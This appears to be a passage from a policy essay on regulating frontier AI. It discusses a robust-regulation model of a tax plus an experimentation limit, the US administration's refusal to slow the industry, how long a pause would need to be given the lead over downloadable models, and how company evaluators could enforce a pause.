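Economic theory offers one simple design for such a rule. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator who doesn't know how a developer will learn about a risky technology. The paper finds that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on experimentation, can give the best worst-case outcome. The tax makes the developer pay for some of the risk, and the limit stops an overly optimistic developer from going too far.

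For frontier AI, the limit might apply to the size of training runs until they pass agreed safety tests. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, but a badly chosen limit could block harmless research or allow dangerous research. A policy that does best in the worst case may also be stricter than necessary in more likely cases.

President Donald Trump has refused to slow the industry down. He vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The best argument for his position is that US law doesn't bind foreign developers, who could use an American pause to catch up.

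The effect of a pause depends on its length and the size of the lead. Suppose the best freely downloadable models, which anyone can develop further, trail the frontier by four months. A two-week pause by the leading companies would reduce the gap from about 17 weeks to 15. A four-month pause could eliminate it, unless the developers of the downloadable models rely on copying the leaders and slow down too. A country therefore seems able to pause briefly and keep its lead, but a long pause would probably need foreign cooperation.

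Any agreement also has to be enforceable, because a developer that secretly keeps training while the others wait gains more than it would in an ordinary race. Evaluators inside the companies could help enforce a pause, but they would need access to records of how each company used its computers, including for unannounced projects. They would also need to stay long enough to check fixes, which METR and Redwood were unable to do at OpenAI.
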